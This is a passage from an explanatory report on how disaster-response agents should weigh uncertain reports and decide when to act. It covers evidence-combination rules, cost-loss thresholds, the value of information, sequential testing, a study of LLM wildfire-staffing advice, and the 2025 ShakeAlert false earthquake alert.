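The last row comes from Dempster's rule of combination, which multiplies every share from one source by every share from the other. The post's 50% for flooding times the neighbour's undivided 60% gives 30% for flooding. The post's undivided 50% times the neighbour's 40% for dry gives 20% for dry, and multiplying the two undivided shares leaves 30% undivided. The remaining 20% comes from combining "flooding" with "dry". Because these contradict each other, the rule discards that share and scales the others up to total 100%.

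Evidence can also support a group of possibilities without favoring any one of them. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a patient whose jaundice has four possible causes, and a finding that supports a category of causes but no single cause. Similarly, smoke seen from a hill may support a fire in either of two adjoining buildings. Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992), in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, answered critics by connecting Dempster-Shafer theory to ordinary probability, showing that its results can be read as ranges of possible probabilities.

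### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One puts 99% on meningitis and 1% on a brain tumour, and the other puts 99% on concussion and 1% on a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a combined share of 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The other 99.99% falls on contradictory pairs of diagnoses, so the rule discards it and scales the tumour up to 100%, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely. Similarly, if two witnesses to a building collapse each put 99% on a trapped person being in a different wing and 1% on the basement, an agent using the rule would send the crew to the basement.

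Some replies blame the way Zadeh set up the problem. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, credits this view to Rolf Haenni and works out its own version. The first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, so the guide assumes the patient has what one doctor or the other diagnosed. About 98% of the support then goes to "meningitis or concussion", without distinguishing between the two. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left Zadeh's original unsolved.

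Other writers changed how the rule handles contradiction. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that Philippe Smets kept the contradiction visible as a sign that the truth may lie outside the list of possibilities. Ronald Yager moved it to "unknown". Smarandache and Dezert compare both approaches with their own rule in *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence* (2004). With either Smets's or Yager's change, a duty officer would see that the witnesses disagree almost completely, which is more useful than a confident answer that neither witness gave.

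A simpler remedy is to check how much the sources conflict before using the rule, or to trust each source a little less. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* replies that no theory fixes in advance how much conflict is too much, and that reducing trust does not repair the rule. In practice, though, a small reduction helps a lot. If each doctor puts 97% on their favoured diagnosis and 1% on the tumour, and leaves 2% undivided among the three diagnoses, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 49% each and the tumour about 1%.

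The zeros cause this problem, and Bayes' rule has it too. Multiplying the doctors' original percentages as ordinary probabilities, with equal priors, also makes the tumour certain. Whichever method an agent uses, it should never give a possibility zero probability based on a single source. Dempster's rule also assumes that sources are independent, so copied posts can inflate its result. Three posts trusted at 50% each raise belief in flooding to 87.5%, even if two of them are copies and the right figure is 50%. For the care home, Bayes' rule with realistic likelihood ratios would probably be good enough, provided the agent also shows how much evidence its estimate is based on.

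### Old reports

Reports go out of date at different rates, depending on what they describe. A collapsed bridge will still be down tomorrow, but the depth of water in a street may change within minutes.

Many systems reduce the weight of a report as it ages, which moves the estimate back towards the prior probability. That prior may be wrong when the river is rising, so it is better to estimate how the situation changes. Suppose a crew accurately reports a street as dry at eight o'clock, and the agent puts the probability of flooding at 10%. In each hour that follows, a dry street has a 20% chance of flooding and a flooded one has a 5% chance of draining. Without any new report, the probability of flooding rises to about 28% at nine, 41% at ten and 50% at eleven, by which time the agent should no longer assume the street is dry. If the rates stay the same, the probability approaches 80%.

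Wang and colleagues' 2012 method treats the data as fixed, so the computer has to start from scratch whenever new reports arrive. They suggested updating the estimate as each report comes in.

### One place, one incident

The agent has to decide which reports concern the same event before it multiplies any likelihood ratios. If it wrongly merges two incidents, reports of one will seem to confirm the other, and the second emergency may disappear from the list. The New Orleans triage tool could miss a heart attack next to a car crash in this way. If the agent wrongly splits one incident, several crews may go to the same address.

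Similar wording is a poor guide to which reports belong together. For the hurricane tweets, Wang and colleagues used the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words they contain in total. "Bridge closed" and "bridge not closed" share two of three words, so they score 67% and could end up in one group as if they agreed. "Care home under water" and "flooding at Riverside" share no words and score zero, even if Riverside is the name of the care home. A map, a list of local names and the time of observation would separate the first pair or join the second far more reliably.

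The agent can account for uncertainty about which place a post describes. If a post would have a ratio of 3 if it concerned the care home, but has only a 60% chance of concerning it, and an unrelated post has a ratio of 1, the effective ratio is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.2. Three independent posts of this kind and the gauge reading would put the probability of flooding at 77%, compared with 90% if the location were certain.

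### A language model with map data

A language model can write fluently about a fire without having data on how close the fire is to a town. Chen, Li and colleagues tried to correct this in *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (October 2025) by giving the model matched map and Earth data. Their software groups satellite detections of heat that are within 3 kilometres of each other and draws a daily outline around each group. It then looks up the population, land cover, weather and nearest fire stations for each outline, and puts the results into a short text with fixed fields and units. It also adds similar days from earlier fires. The language model uses this text to recommend how many people to assign and how much money to spend that day.

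The researchers used 14 large California wildfires from 2020, nine as past cases to draw on and five as test cases. They compared each day's recommendation with the staffing and cost that incident commanders had recorded. They tested ten general-purpose language models, without extra training for the task, against a time-series neural network and a simple physical formula based on the fire's heat and size. The table gives the average error for staffing, but the researchers do not state the units.

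| Fire | Physical formula | Best language model | Language models that beat the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CZU August Lightning | 3.22 | 2.28 (o3-mini) | 3 of 10 |
| El Dorado | 1.26 | 0.91 (GPT-5-mini) | 4 of 10 |
| LNU Lightning Complex | 4.50 | 1.23 (o3-mini) | 8 of 10 |
| SCU Lightning Complex | 1.90 | 1.08 (GPT-4o-mini) | 6 of 10 |
| August Complex | 2.70 | 2.52 (o3-mini) | 3 of 10 |

In Chen and colleagues' results, a language model had the lowest error on every fire, but the best one varied from fire to fire, and a fire agency would have had to choose before knowing the result. GPT-5-mini was the best on El Dorado but the second worst of the ten on SCU, with an error of 3.05. In 26 of the 50 comparisons, the language model did worse than the formula. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that language models with map data consistently outperform the other methods.

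The evidence that the map data helped is also mixed. In one case that the researchers selected, GPT-5 without the map data recommended two to three times as many people as commanders had assigned to the SCU fire. With the map data, it took account of the low population nearby and came much closer. In another, GPT-5-mini without the map data estimated the cost of the CZU fire at less than a quarter of the true figure on the peak days. But in an additional comparison, a version that received only a text summary of the fire's recent history and similar past days had a lower staffing error on the CZU fire than seven of the ten models with map data. A version of GPT-5 that searched the web but did not have the structured map data had the lowest staffing error on the El Dorado fire.

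The fires were five years old by the time of the web search, and news reports and official summaries had included their staffing and costs. A model could have found these figures online or been trained on them, and the study describes no check for this. A model also scores better in the comparison by matching what commanders did. But many large fires were burning in California at once in August 2020, so a fire may have been assigned fewer people than it needed.

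For an agent with incomplete data, the most useful part of the design is probably how it handles gaps. The software marks a missing value as missing instead of replacing it with zero. On days when the satellites detected no heat from the CZU fire, o3-mini still recommended a small force for patrols, but the researchers had told it in the instructions that a lack of detections did not mean the fire was out. The researchers excluded days with missing or inconsistent official records from the test. The model also had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, but the researchers do not report whether its confident answers were more accurate. All the inputs came from satellites and databases, so the experiment did not test what a model does when a caller says the road is clear and a crew says it is on fire.

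## When is the information too thin to act on?

How much evidence an agent needs depends on what it is about to do. In the care-home example, the gauge and one genuine post give a 49% probability of flooding. That is more than enough to justify a mark on the duty officer's screen, but it may not justify carrying frail residents out to boats at night, since some could be hurt on the way. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, more than 50 hospital patients and care-home residents died during or soon after their evacuation.

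### Weighing the cost of acting against the loss it prevents

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such choices, called the cost–loss rule. Let C be the harm that acting does whether or not the danger is real, such as injuries during an evacuation. Let L be the loss that acting prevents if the danger is real, and p the posterior probability that it is. Acting does harm C every time. Holding does harm L only when the danger is real, so over many similar evenings it averages p × L. Acting is better when p × L is greater than C, which gives the rule:

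act if p > C/L

Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of disaster exceeds C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, illustrate this rule with a regional governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane. If protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 10%. A governor who follows the rule will then order many evacuations for hurricanes that never arrive. When a well-calibrated forecast gives a 15% chance, 85% of evacuations will be false alarms, but evacuating every time still does less harm on average than never evacuating.

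Suppose that evacuating the care home causes 6 invented units of harm, and that a flood would cause 10 if the residents stayed. The threshold for evacuating is then a flood probability of 6/10, or 60%. If the three posts are independent and the probability is 90%, staying causes 9 units of harm on average, compared with 6 for evacuating, so the agent should recommend evacuation. If two of the posts are copies and the probability is 49%, staying causes only 4.9 on average, so the agent should not recommend it.

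There may also be a way to protect the residents that involves a smaller loss than evacuation. Suppose a crew can help the staff move everyone upstairs, which causes a loss of 1 but halves the loss from a flood. Moving them prevents a loss of 5 if the flood comes, so it is better than doing nothing when the chance of a flood is above 1/5, or 20%. At 49%, the average loss is 1 + 0.49 × 5, or 3.45, which is lower than for either holding or evacuating. The reports can therefore be strong enough to justify moving the residents upstairs even when they are too weak to justify evacuation.

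Adding this option also changes the best choice at 90%, where moving upstairs costs 5.5 and evacuating costs 6. The 60% threshold was correct only for a choice between evacuating and doing nothing. If moving upstairs prevented only 40% of the loss, perhaps because the building might lose power for days, it would be the best choice at probabilities between 25% and 83%, and evacuating would be best above that. An agent that considers only evacuating and doing nothing can therefore give bad advice even when it applies the rule correctly.

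Because thresholds differ so much, an agent that reports only "flood" or "no flood" has applied one threshold for everyone. Palmer and Richardson show the effect of this with forecasts of more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day over Europe in summer 2014. They compared a single detailed forecast with an ensemble, which runs the weather model many times and uses the share of runs with heavy rain as the probability. The ensemble was more useful to decision makers at every cost–loss ratio. For those with a very low or very high ratio, the single forecast was no more useful than knowing how often such rain usually falls.

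### What a further check is worth

Before choosing, the agent could send a drone. Suppose the drone can establish with certainty whether the care home is flooding. The agent then recommends evacuation only when the flood is real, which is on 49% of such evenings. Each evacuation does a harm of 6, so the average harm is 2.9. However, the flight takes time, and if the flood is real the delay does extra harm, D. The average harm from checking is therefore 2.9 + 0.49 × D, compared with 4.9 from holding, so checking is better than holding only if D is below 4. If D is above 4, a late evacuation does more harm than the flood itself, which does 10, and finding the flood no longer helps.

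Sending the drone first is better than moving the residents upstairs at once only if D is below about 1, so the flight would have to be quick or the water slow. Once the residents are upstairs, they should stay there whatever the camera shows, because the remaining loss is 5 and evacuating would incur a loss of 6.

As a working definition, information is too thin to act on when a further check could change the decision and is worth the delay. If no available check meets both conditions, the agent has to choose with the information it has, however poor. Benchmarks of language-model agents test whether an agent notices that a fact is missing, but noticing is not enough, because many missing facts would not change the decision.

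For example, the delivery driver's report of a dry car park would lower the probability from 90% only to 63%, which is still above the 60% threshold. If evacuating and holding are the only options, an agent at 90% should not delay an evacuation to ring him. An agent at 49% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least about 1.6 to cross the threshold, so another vague post with a ratio of 1.3 would raise the estimate slightly without changing the decision.

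The value of information is how much loss a further check is expected to avoid, compared with deciding now. The decision analyst Ronald Howard gave the idea its standard form in 1966. He argued that the importance of an uncertainty depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities. The next table gives the value of a perfect, instant check in the care-home example when the only options are to hold or evacuate.

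| Probability of flooding | Better choice without a check | Average harm without a check | Average harm with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (gauge only) | Hold | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 49% (one original post) | Hold | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 74% (two original posts) | Evacuate | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 90% (three original posts) | Evacuate | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The value peaks at the threshold, at 2.4, and falls as the probability moves towards 0% or 100%. An agent that always checks the most alarming report would therefore often send the drone to buildings where the right decision is already clear.

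Real checks can also be wrong. The UBC Wiki, a teaching resource at the University of British Columbia, distinguishes the value of imperfect information from that of perfect information, which it compares to the most a gambler would pay a fortune teller for the result of a match. Suppose the drone's camera works poorly in the dark, so that it shows water on 90% of the evenings when the home is flooding and 10% of the evenings when it is dry. At 49%, the value of the flight falls from 2.0 to about 1.5. The flight is still worthwhile, but it now justifies less delay.

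### When to stop collecting reports

Reports usually arrive one at a time, so the agent has to decide after each one whether to wait for another. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives the classic method for making this decision. An agent using it sets an upper and a lower limit and multiplies the likelihood ratios of the reports as they come in. If the product rises above the upper limit, the agent concludes that the event is real. If it falls below the lower limit, the agent concludes that it is not. If the product stays between the limits, the agent collects another report.

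The limits depend on the error rates the user will accept. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms on dry evenings and β the acceptable rate of misses on flood evenings, the upper limit is roughly (1 − β)/α and the lower limit roughly β/(1 − α). With both rates at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

Suppose each report is right three times in four, so a report of water has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a report of dry ground has a ratio of 1/3. The agent stops once one kind of report leads the other by three, when the combined ratio favors that conclusion by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1. This takes 5.6 reports on average, and the conclusion is wrong about 3.6% of the time. An agent that followed the majority of a fixed number of reports would need 11 to be as accurate. The first agent needs fewer on average because it can stop early when the first few reports agree. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948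 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

If the street is dry, the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 and causes a false alarm is at most 5%, however many reports the agent collects. But this guarantee, like the test itself, depends on independent reports and correct likelihood ratios. Three copies of one mistaken post, counted as separate reports, would raise the product to 27 and cause a false alarm.

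Wald's test also has no deadline. It assumes that waiting for the tenth report does no more harm than waiting for the first, but a river may flood homes before the tenth report arrives. As the harm from delay grows, the agent should move the two limits closer together until they meet and it has to choose.

A more general method is to model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which allows the situation to change while the agent investigates. The agent can't see the true state of the world, such as which buildings are flooded, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and report. A solution is a plan that gives the best action for each set of probabilities, counting both the immediate harm and the choices left for later. Such a plan might send the drone at nine o'clock because the only boat leaves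 for another district at ten. It might also send a crew partly so that they can report what they find.

An abstract of *To protect or not to protect* (1990) describes a simpler method related to this one, in which a decision maker repeatedly chooses whether to protect against an event, using a forecast for the next period. The model treats events in different periods as independent, which may suit some kinds of bad weather but not a river that is already high. Solving a POMDP exactly soon becomes impractical, since just 20 buildings, each flooded or dry, have more than a million possible combinations. Programs therefore approximate, for instance by simulating a limited number of possible futures.

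### Waiting for evidence on the road

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, October 2026) is a simulation study that compares waiting with deciding at once. It models vehicles that warn one another by radio about hazards such as accidents and flooded roads. A vehicle approaching a reported hazard must decide whether to take another route before it is close enough to check the report. Some of the other vehicles deliberately hide real hazards or report false ones.

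Each report in the simulation has a weight between 0 and 1, which is the product of the sender's record of honesty, the sender's closeness to the hazard and the freshness of the report. The software combines the reports with Yager's rule, which counts contradictory evidence as "unknown". If the support for "hazard" and the support for "no hazard" differ by at least 0.10, the vehicle decides. Otherwise it drives on and recalculates every second until it is 250 metres from the hazard, where it would see the hazard itself.

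The most useful comparison is with a rule that combines reports the same way but always decides as soon as it has a report. Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested both rules in a simulated city grid with 150 vehicles, under 14 kinds of attack and with up to 40% of the vehicles lying. The tests covered three policies for what a vehicle does if it is still unsure at the end. The results are per 1,000 encounters with a possible hazard.

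| Rule | Missed hazards | Unnecessary detours |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Wait, and keep to the route if still unsure | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Wait, and follow the best guess if still unsure | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Wait, and take the detour if still unsure | 84.5 | 123.2 |

Waiting and then making a best guess reduced both kinds of error in all 43 combinations of attack and share of liars. An agent that stops at "not enough information" has in effect chosen not to act, and waiting followed by inaction missed more than a third more hazards than deciding at once. Abasıkeleş-Turgut concludes that abstention helps as a way of waiting for better evidence but does not work as a final answer.

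Which of the three policies is best depends on how much harm a missed hazard does compared with an unnecessary detour. By the figures in the table, taking the detour is best if a miss does more than about 3.6 times as much harm. Keeping to the route is better than acting on the best guess only if a miss does well under half as much harm, which will rarely be true of a flooded road.

Waiting helped modestly, with 4 fewer misses and 14 fewer detours per 1,000 encounters, partly because the rule rarely abstains. A single report with a weight of 0.10 is enough for a decision, and a report from a new vehicle halfway to the edge of the hazard zone still has a weight of 0.125 when it is halfway to its expiry. Vehicles were still unsure at the end in only about 5.5% of the encounters for which they had any report, and in 1.8% in denser traffic, where more reports were available.

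The error rate among firm decisions fell from 7.2% to 4.7%, but that measure alone would have made abstention look better than it was, because it doesn't count a vehicle that remains unsure and drives into floodwater as an error. A fair test of a disaster-response agent has to include what happens after it abstains.

These results come from a simulation with perfect radio reception, one street layout and a constant threshold for every hazard. Waiting also did little harm in it, because vehicles decided only about one metre closer to the hazard on average, and new evidence kept arriving as other vehicles passed. At the care home, though, the phone may go unanswered while the water rises. An agent that abstains there should set a time limit and a default action, such as sending the crew to move the residents upstairs if nobody has answered within ten minutes.

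### Checking one report means leaving others

The calculation for the drone assumed that it had nothing else to do. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied people who always have something else to do. In a control room in Cwmbran, Wales, two members of staff decide where to send the country's specialist critical-care teams, which bring the skills of an intensive care unit to a patient by helicopter or car. Nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day appear on their list, and they send a team to about 15 of them. The ordinary ambulance service deals with every call, whether or not they send a team.

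The staff narrow the list by opening a call to read the notes, then listening in or ringing the scene, and then deciding whether to send a team. They open more than half of all calls but investigate fewer than 2% in full detail. The list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and can reach 250 at busy ones, but a screen shows fewer than 50 at once.

Wilson and colleagues observe that deciding to look further into one call has a clear benefit, but that it is easy to overlook the other calls staff are not reviewing in the meantime. The standard for opening a call therefore changes with the workload. Staff can read about cases that are probably minor on a quiet day, but on a busy day they have to pass over similar calls or read each one faster.

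An agent should compare each check with the best other use of the same time. Suppose four care homes have the four probabilities in the table of check values, and a duty officer has time to ring two of them. Assume for simplicity that each call settles the matter. Ringing the homes at 49% and 74% reduces the average harm by about 3.5, while ringing the two that look worst, at 74% and 90%, reduces it by only about 2.2. If evacuating and holding are the only options, the home at 90% should be evacuated without a call. The home at 24% may have to go unchecked, although a call there would be worthwhile if the officer had more time.

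The downside of acting also depends on how many teams are free. These specialist teams have four air bases in Wales, and staff try to confirm details before sending a team because it might otherwise be unavailable for a patient who needs it more. That risk is greater when they send the last free team than when they send the first. In the river town, C should likewise rise when only one boat remains, and so should the action threshold.

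It is hard to train software for this work because the standard for opening a call keeps changing. Wilson and colleagues point out that nobody can permanently label a past call as worth opening, because the answer depends on which other calls were waiting at the time. The service once let call-takers flag calls for the critical-care staff, but the flags produced many false alarms and misses, and the service removed them. The staff wanted any software support to be limited to the early part of the process and not to recommend sending a team.

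This evidence comes from more than 50 hours of watching people in the control room and 22 hours of detailed recording. The researchers did not test any AI system, and the emergencies were routine. A large disaster would presumably make the competition for attention worse, since calls would arrive faster and more of them would be serious.

### Who decides what the harm is worth?

The analysis so far relies on C and L, and people may reasonably dispute both. Palmer and Richardson accept that a loss can include human suffering, but someone must still put a number on it to apply the rule. A care-home manager who has seen residents injured during a move may set C at 8, while a fire chief who has recovered bodies from a flooded ground floor may set it at 3.

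The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L, and a rough estimate of that ratio is often enough, so their disagreement matters less than it first appears to. With L at 10, the two of them would set the threshold at 80% and 30%. Both would evacuate at 90% and hold at 20%, so they need to settle the argument only for probabilities between 30% and 80%. An agency that refuses to give numbers still makes the comparison implicitly. If it regularly evacuates at 30% and holds at 25%, it is behaving as if C were between 25% and 30% of L.

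A different objection is that the rule minimises average harm, but an agency may care more about avoiding a catastrophe. Stephenson (2025) studied this mathematically in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. His example is a month of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs on average one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The forecasting system can be adjusted to catch more of the dangerous days, but it then gives more false alarms.

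Average loss was lowest when the system warned on 8% of the safe days, or about two false alarms a month. To limit the losses in unusually bad months, it had to warn on 23% of the safe days, or almost seven false alarms a month. By Stephenson's formulas, the share of dangerous days with a warning rises from just under half to three-quarters. But the average monthly loss also rises, from 0.81 to 0.99 times the loss from one unprotected event. Never protecting would average 1.00, so in this example guarding against the worst months removes nearly all of the average saving. The calculation assumes that the days are independent and that the hazard is equally likely on each, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't give a figure an agency could adopt.

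Agencies can decide before an emergency what information is enough to act on. In the Red Cross and Red Crescent's forecast-based financing, a national society agrees which forecast will trigger action, what its staff will then do and how much money will be available. When a forecast crosses the trigger, staff can use the money without a new appeal or debate. In July 2017, the Bangladesh Red Crescent gave about 1,000 households roughly $60 each shortly before floods on the Brahmaputra peaked.

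Setting the trigger in advance lets the people who will bear the consequences debate those consequences while nobody is under pressure. They can also check how often the trigger would have been met in past years, and how often a flood followed. They have to accept from the start that some payments will be made for floods that never happen. This is easier to accept with cash than with an evacuation, because $60 still helps a poor family if no flood comes.

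The same arrangement could set a disaster-response agent's thresholds for action, so that the software would not have to decide how much weight to give an injured resident. However, a trigger tied to a river forecast would not change if a care home stopped answering its phone or the last boat had left. The agreement would need to state who may depart from it and on what grounds.

### What if nobody trusts the probability?

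Someone had to estimate the prior probability and the likelihood ratios behind the 49% in the example, so the figure is less precise than it looks. *Decision Theory*, a philosophical introduction to the subject, calls it ambiguity when the decision maker partly lacks the relevant probabilities. Comparing a doubtful probability with an exact threshold may give a false impression of rigour.

If an agent has a track record, the agency can correct for some of this. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that in practice users choose their threshold based on how the forecasts have performed. If streets to which the agent gave a 40% chance of flooding have flooded 60% of the time, an agency that wants to act when the true chance is 60% should act when the agent reports 40%. This correction requires many comparable cases, and a town may have only five floods on record.

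Without such a record, the agent can work with a range of probabilities. If the only doubt is whether the three posts are copies, the probability lies between 49% and 90%. Moving the residents upstairs does less harm than either holding or evacuating throughout that range, so the agent doesn't need to know the exact probability. A choice that works well across the whole range is called robust, and an agent should look for one before it spends time refining its estimate.

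When no option is best across the whole range of possible probabilities, the agent needs another rule, and different rules can lead to different choices. One rule is to choose the action with the lowest worst-case average harm. If the agent knows nothing about a building, the probability could be anything from 0% to 100%. Holding could then cause up to 10 units of harm, while evacuating always causes 6, so an agent following this rule would evacuate every building it had no information about. Another rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the harm from the chosen action and the harm from the best action in hindsight. Holding could be up to 4 units worse than the best choice and evacuating up to 6 units worse, so an agent following this rule would hold.

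Neither answer is satisfactory for a silent care home. Moving the residents upstairs would be at most 1 worse than the best choice, which is a good argument for small protective steps when the probabilities are poorly known. Network Rail took such a step in Lancaster in December 2025, when it stopped trains to inspect a bridge after a picture appeared to show serious damage. A protective step can give the agent time to check, and the range of probabilities helps to identify what to check. In the river town, the gap between 49% and 90% depends entirely on whether three posts contain the same picture, which the agent can often find out in a minute or two by comparing the images.

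## What have false and late warnings shown about relying on sensors?

An earthquake warning system has only seconds to act, so it must usually warn people on sensor data alone. ShakeAlert on the US West Coast and Google's network of Android phones are automatic warning systems in daily use, not language-model agents. Between them, they have warned people of an earthquake that never happened and failed to warn millions about one that killed tens of thousands.

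### An earthquake that did not happen

On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people in California and Nevada of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not occurred.

The false alert began with five seismometers near the state border. In a preliminary account, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the US Geological Survey, which operates ShakeAlert, reports that three of them gave false readings because communications between Reno and the system's processing centres malfunctioned. The fourth was faulty. The fifth stood in a built-up area and picked up local noise, which is common at such sites but rarely strong enough to matter.

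The software treated the five signals as one earthquake. It normally requires signals from at least four stations, and the bad link had supplied three. According to the automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025), the first message went out at 8:07:09 a.m., with shaking expected in Carson City about 7 seconds later and in Reno after about 12. An estimate of magnitude 5 or more also triggers a government alert to phones wherever the software predicts at least light shaking, so the warning went out that way as well as through an app and the phones' operating systems.

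Graff (2025) reports in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that a false alert reached phones as far away as San Francisco. USGS removed the earthquake from its website moments later, but people had already received an instruction to drop and hold on. A Berkeley scientist who works on ShakeAlert told Graff that the system should have discarded the bad data, and that this was the first mistaken warning since public alerts began in 2019. The head of ShakeAlert's operations team told KQED that earlier alerts had sometimes reached too many people, but that this was the first sent when there was no earthquake.

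Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said in December that a faulty power system at one station had played a part. That fits the later USGS account if the power fault caused the communications fault, but USGS doesn't mention a power fault. In a letter, five members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) had asked what safeguards check unusual readings before an alert goes out. USGS replied in general terms in its January statement. It conceded that the safeguards "proved insufficient in this case" and promised to change how the software handles false triggers. No fuller official account of the cause appears to have followed by October 2026.

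When a real earthquake of about magnitude 5.7 struck the same region in December 2024, the final message used data from 31 stations, and the magnitude estimate changed slightly as the data came in (ShakeAlert (2024)). The false earthquake's messages used data from five stations, and the estimate stayed at 5.9 throughout. These differences would be a poor way to decide whether to send an alert, though, because the real earthquake's final message came 20 seconds after the first.

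After the false alert, operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations. This prevents a repeat but makes the system more likely to miss a nearby earthquake while they are disconnected. On 13 April 2026, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake hit Lyon County, where ShakeAlert had placed the false one. ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026) reports that the system sent a notification across the region and that people could feel the earthquake.

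False detections had continued in the meantime. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that one evening in March, the USGS automatic system listed several earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 in northern California that had not happened. No loud phone alarms followed, but an agent that treated the public earthquake list as confirmed would have been wrong several times that evening.

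### Why agreement between linked stations is weak evidence

Agreement among five stations is much weaker evidence when a shared fault can affect several of them at once. Suppose, with invented rates, that each station gives a false reading in one out of every 1,000 one-minute windows. If the faults are independent, all five stations give false readings together once in 10¹⁵ windows. If a fault in a shared link also causes false readings at three of the stations once in 10,000 windows, all five give false readings together about once in 10¹⁰ windows, which is 100,000 times as often.

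Because the software needs only four stations, the more relevant figure is how often at least four fail together.

| Assumption about the faults | All five stations fail | At least four of the five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 window in 10¹⁵ | 1 window in 200 billion, or once in about 380,000 years |
| Three stations share a link | 1 window in 10¹⁰ | 1 window in 5 million, or once in about 9.5 years |

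An engineer who assumed that failures were independent would expect a false alarm once in 380,000 years and dismiss the risk, but with the shared link, the same equipment would produce one about every decade.

The shared link also makes an alert weaker evidence of an earthquake. Suppose a real earthquake of this size strikes the area once in 10 million windows, or about every 19 years, and always registers at all five stations. If the stations fail independently, an alert based on four stations agreeing is about 20,000 times more likely to be real than false. With the shared link, it is twice as likely to be false as real, so the probability of an earthquake is only one in three.

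One remedy is to count all the stations on one link as a single source, just as an agent should count copied posts once. If the USGS account is right, the five stations in December amounted to three independent sources, one fewer than the software's minimum. But stations in a thinly covered region may all depend on one link, and a strict rule would then delay or block warnings of real earthquakes there. The software can also check whether neighbouring working stations recorded shaking, since a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would shake them too. These checks require a record of which stations share power, communications and software, and which are working at that moment.

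USGS and the Nevada laboratory are preparing a plan to extend ShakeAlert to Nevada, which will go to Congress with a funding request (University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026)). The extension would require more stations in the state, but these would add little protection against a repeat of what happened in December if they all sent their data through the same connection.

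### Seconds of warning against certainty

The damaging waves of an earthquake travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. If a system sends its alert 6 seconds after the earthquake begins, the waves have covered about 21 kilometres, and everyone within that distance gets the alert too late. A town 60 kilometres away gets about 11 seconds of warning. If the system waits 5 more seconds for confirmation from other stations, the town gets 6 seconds, and the area with no warning more than triples. The people left without warning are those closest to the earthquake, where the shaking is usually worst.

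These seconds are a large part of the warning time a system can give. The longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking were between 5 and 55 seconds in the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*.

Research on alert thresholds mostly recommends warning people early and accepting more false alarms. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning an ideal system with no delays could give, assuming that nobody can predict an earthquake's final size when it starts. People willing to act on a forecast of fairly light shaking would get longer and more reliable warnings. Those who wanted an alert only for strong shaking would often get it too late, because an earthquake has to grow before the system can forecast strong shaking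 far away.

A second study by some of the same researchers, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019), found that a system will often miss damaging shaking at a particular site, even when the earthquake's size and position are known exactly, because shaking varies so much from place to place. For users who can tolerate false alarms, the researchers recommend sending alerts once expected shaking reaches a level well below the one that causes damage.

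Under the cost–loss rule, this advice suits anyone who can act with little harm, such as an office worker who gets under a desk. It suits a factory less well if a shutdown takes a day to reverse. Even a brief public warning can do some harm. After a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025, at least 359 people in the city were injured, mostly through panic rather than building failures, though it is unclear whether alerts contributed.

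The two studies concern how much shaking should trigger an alert once an earthquake has begun. They do not support accepting weaker evidence that an earthquake is happening, which was the problem in December 2025. A system can set a low threshold for shaking and still require independent sources to confirm the earthquake.

In June 2026, ShakeAlert initially overestimated the size of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California, and its alert reached phones in Reno, more than 180 miles away. The researchers recommend erring in this direction. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, Rowe told Palma (2026) that she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered because the system limited its warnings too tightly.

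### Google's phone alerts and the miss in Türkiye

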